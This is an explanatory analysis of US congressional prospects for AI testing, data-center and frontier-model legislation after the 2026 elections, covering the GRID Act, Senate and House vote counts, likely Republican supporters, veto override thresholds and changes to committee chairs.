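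The GRID Act would not require anyone to test a dangerous AI model. A company that wanted to train one in a new data center in Missouri could meet the act's main requirements, without raising its neighbors' bills, by building a gas plant beside the site, paying for its own water system and disclosing how much power it uses.

A moratorium might still slow frontier AI, because training the largest models takes more and more computing power. Some AI safety advocates would welcome the delay. But companies could keep using their existing data centers and build new ones abroad.

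In Congress, the electricity issue has so far worked more as a substitute for testing legislation. It got floor time in the House and a promise of Trump's signature, while the testing bill never got a committee vote. In September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a "relatively toothless" electricity measure as the only AI action Congress could plausibly take before the election. Neither Marshall nor Husted had signed on to any of the main bills on frontier models. The electricity issue let both answer angry constituents without supporting tests or contradicting the president.

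Hawley and Blumenthal are exceptions because they work on both subjects. Mike Rogers, the Republican who lost the Michigan Senate race, also supported both a data-center moratorium and slower AI development. Organizers who meet residents at a zoning hearing can talk to them afterward about loss of control. Hawley could best connect the two causes in law by adding the testing program to his conditions for ending the moratorium. Until he does, Republicans can support the popular half of his agenda without supporting the rest.

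### The votes in the next Congress

Democrats gained nine Senate seats, in Alaska, Iowa, Kansas, Maine, Mississippi, North Carolina, Ohio, South Carolina and Texas. Their caucus will have 56 members, including two independents, and Republicans will have 44, according to *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska* (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026).

By December 4, Democrats had won 260 House seats and Republicans 173, giving Democrats the largest House majority since the 1990 election (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). Louisiana will decide the last two seats in runoffs on December 12 (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*).

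The table assumes that every member votes and every Democrat votes yes.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | 260 to 262 | 28 to 30 |

Four Republicans is a realistic number. Hawley wrote the testing bill. John Thune has been drafting his own bill on catastrophic risks. John Kennedy and Kevin Cramer took the danger seriously in September when Trump dismissed it. Ashley Moody asked that month how Congress could provide for incident reports, so she might support a bill limited to those. Marsha Blackburn put Hawley's testing program in her own draft and would be another possible supporter if she stays in the Senate after her run for governor of Tennessee.

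The Senate has also lost, or will soon lose, some likely supporters of AI safety legislation. Thom Tillis, who said the danger was not a hoax, is retiring. Susan Collins, one of the few Republicans who opposed the moratorium on state AI laws before its defeat was certain, lost her seat. Lindsey Graham, who endorsed licensing in 2023, died before the election.

The four most plausible Republicans do not all want the same bill. Thune has asked for a "light touch", and many in his party would want a federal law to override state rules. A bill that satisfied them could lose Democrats such as Maria Cantwell, who opposes a weak federal standard that overrides state laws. If it lost three Democrats, the sponsors would need seven Republicans instead of four.

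Finding eleven Republican votes is much harder. Hawley, Thune, Kennedy, Cramer and Moody account for five. The next six might be Chuck Grassley, who led the antitrust bill; Katie Britt, Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, who cosponsored the ban on AI companions for children; and Ricketts and Jim Banks, who sponsored chip controls. None of those six was backing the main frontier bills in October. All eleven would have to vote to override Trump's veto.

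An override would be even harder in the House, where it would need votes from at least 28 Republicans. By October, only four House Republicans had sponsored either the FRONTIER Act or the "kill switch" bill.

Trump might not veto a modest bill. He was willing to sign Husted's bill, and the safety accord he announced in September mentions possible future laws. Democrats could also put testing or incident reports into the next defense bill, which he would find hard to reject. But his "hoax" posts give a senator good reason to plan for a veto.

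### How the populists' position changes

Populist Republicans will have less power in the House. Michele Swers, a professor of government at Georgetown University, told Lee that small groups can "wield a lot of influence" when a majority is narrow, which is why Marjorie Taylor Greene's threat over the state-law moratorium mattered in 2025. With 260 seats, Democrats can pass a bill in the House without any Republicans. They can also stop a preemption bill in either chamber without help from Bannon's audience.

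The populists become more useful for passing a law in the Senate, because a few of their votes could take the Democrats from 56 to 60. Hawley's co-sponsorship will therefore matter more to a Democratic sponsor than it did when the party needed 13 Republicans.

Control of the committees will also change. Ted Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee, where the testing bill has been pending since September 2025. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, will probably succeed him. In the House, the FRONTIER Act is before the Energy and Commerce Committee, whose senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, supports a national data-center moratorium. Ted Lieu's Democratic commission on AI has promised its own plan for the new majority.

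The testing, liability and frontier bills were all still pending in December, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress. The AI LEAD Act will also need a new Democratic sponsor in the Senate, because Dick Durbin is leaving and Juliana Stratton won his seat. The committee approved the GUARD Act unanimously, but the bill would have to go through committee again.

Hawley will lose the chair of the Homeland Security subcommittee where he questioned witnesses about rogue agents. He will no longer be able to schedule its hearings himself, and his investigation of OpenAI will depend more on Democratic cooperation. He worked under these conditions in 2023, on the subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired.
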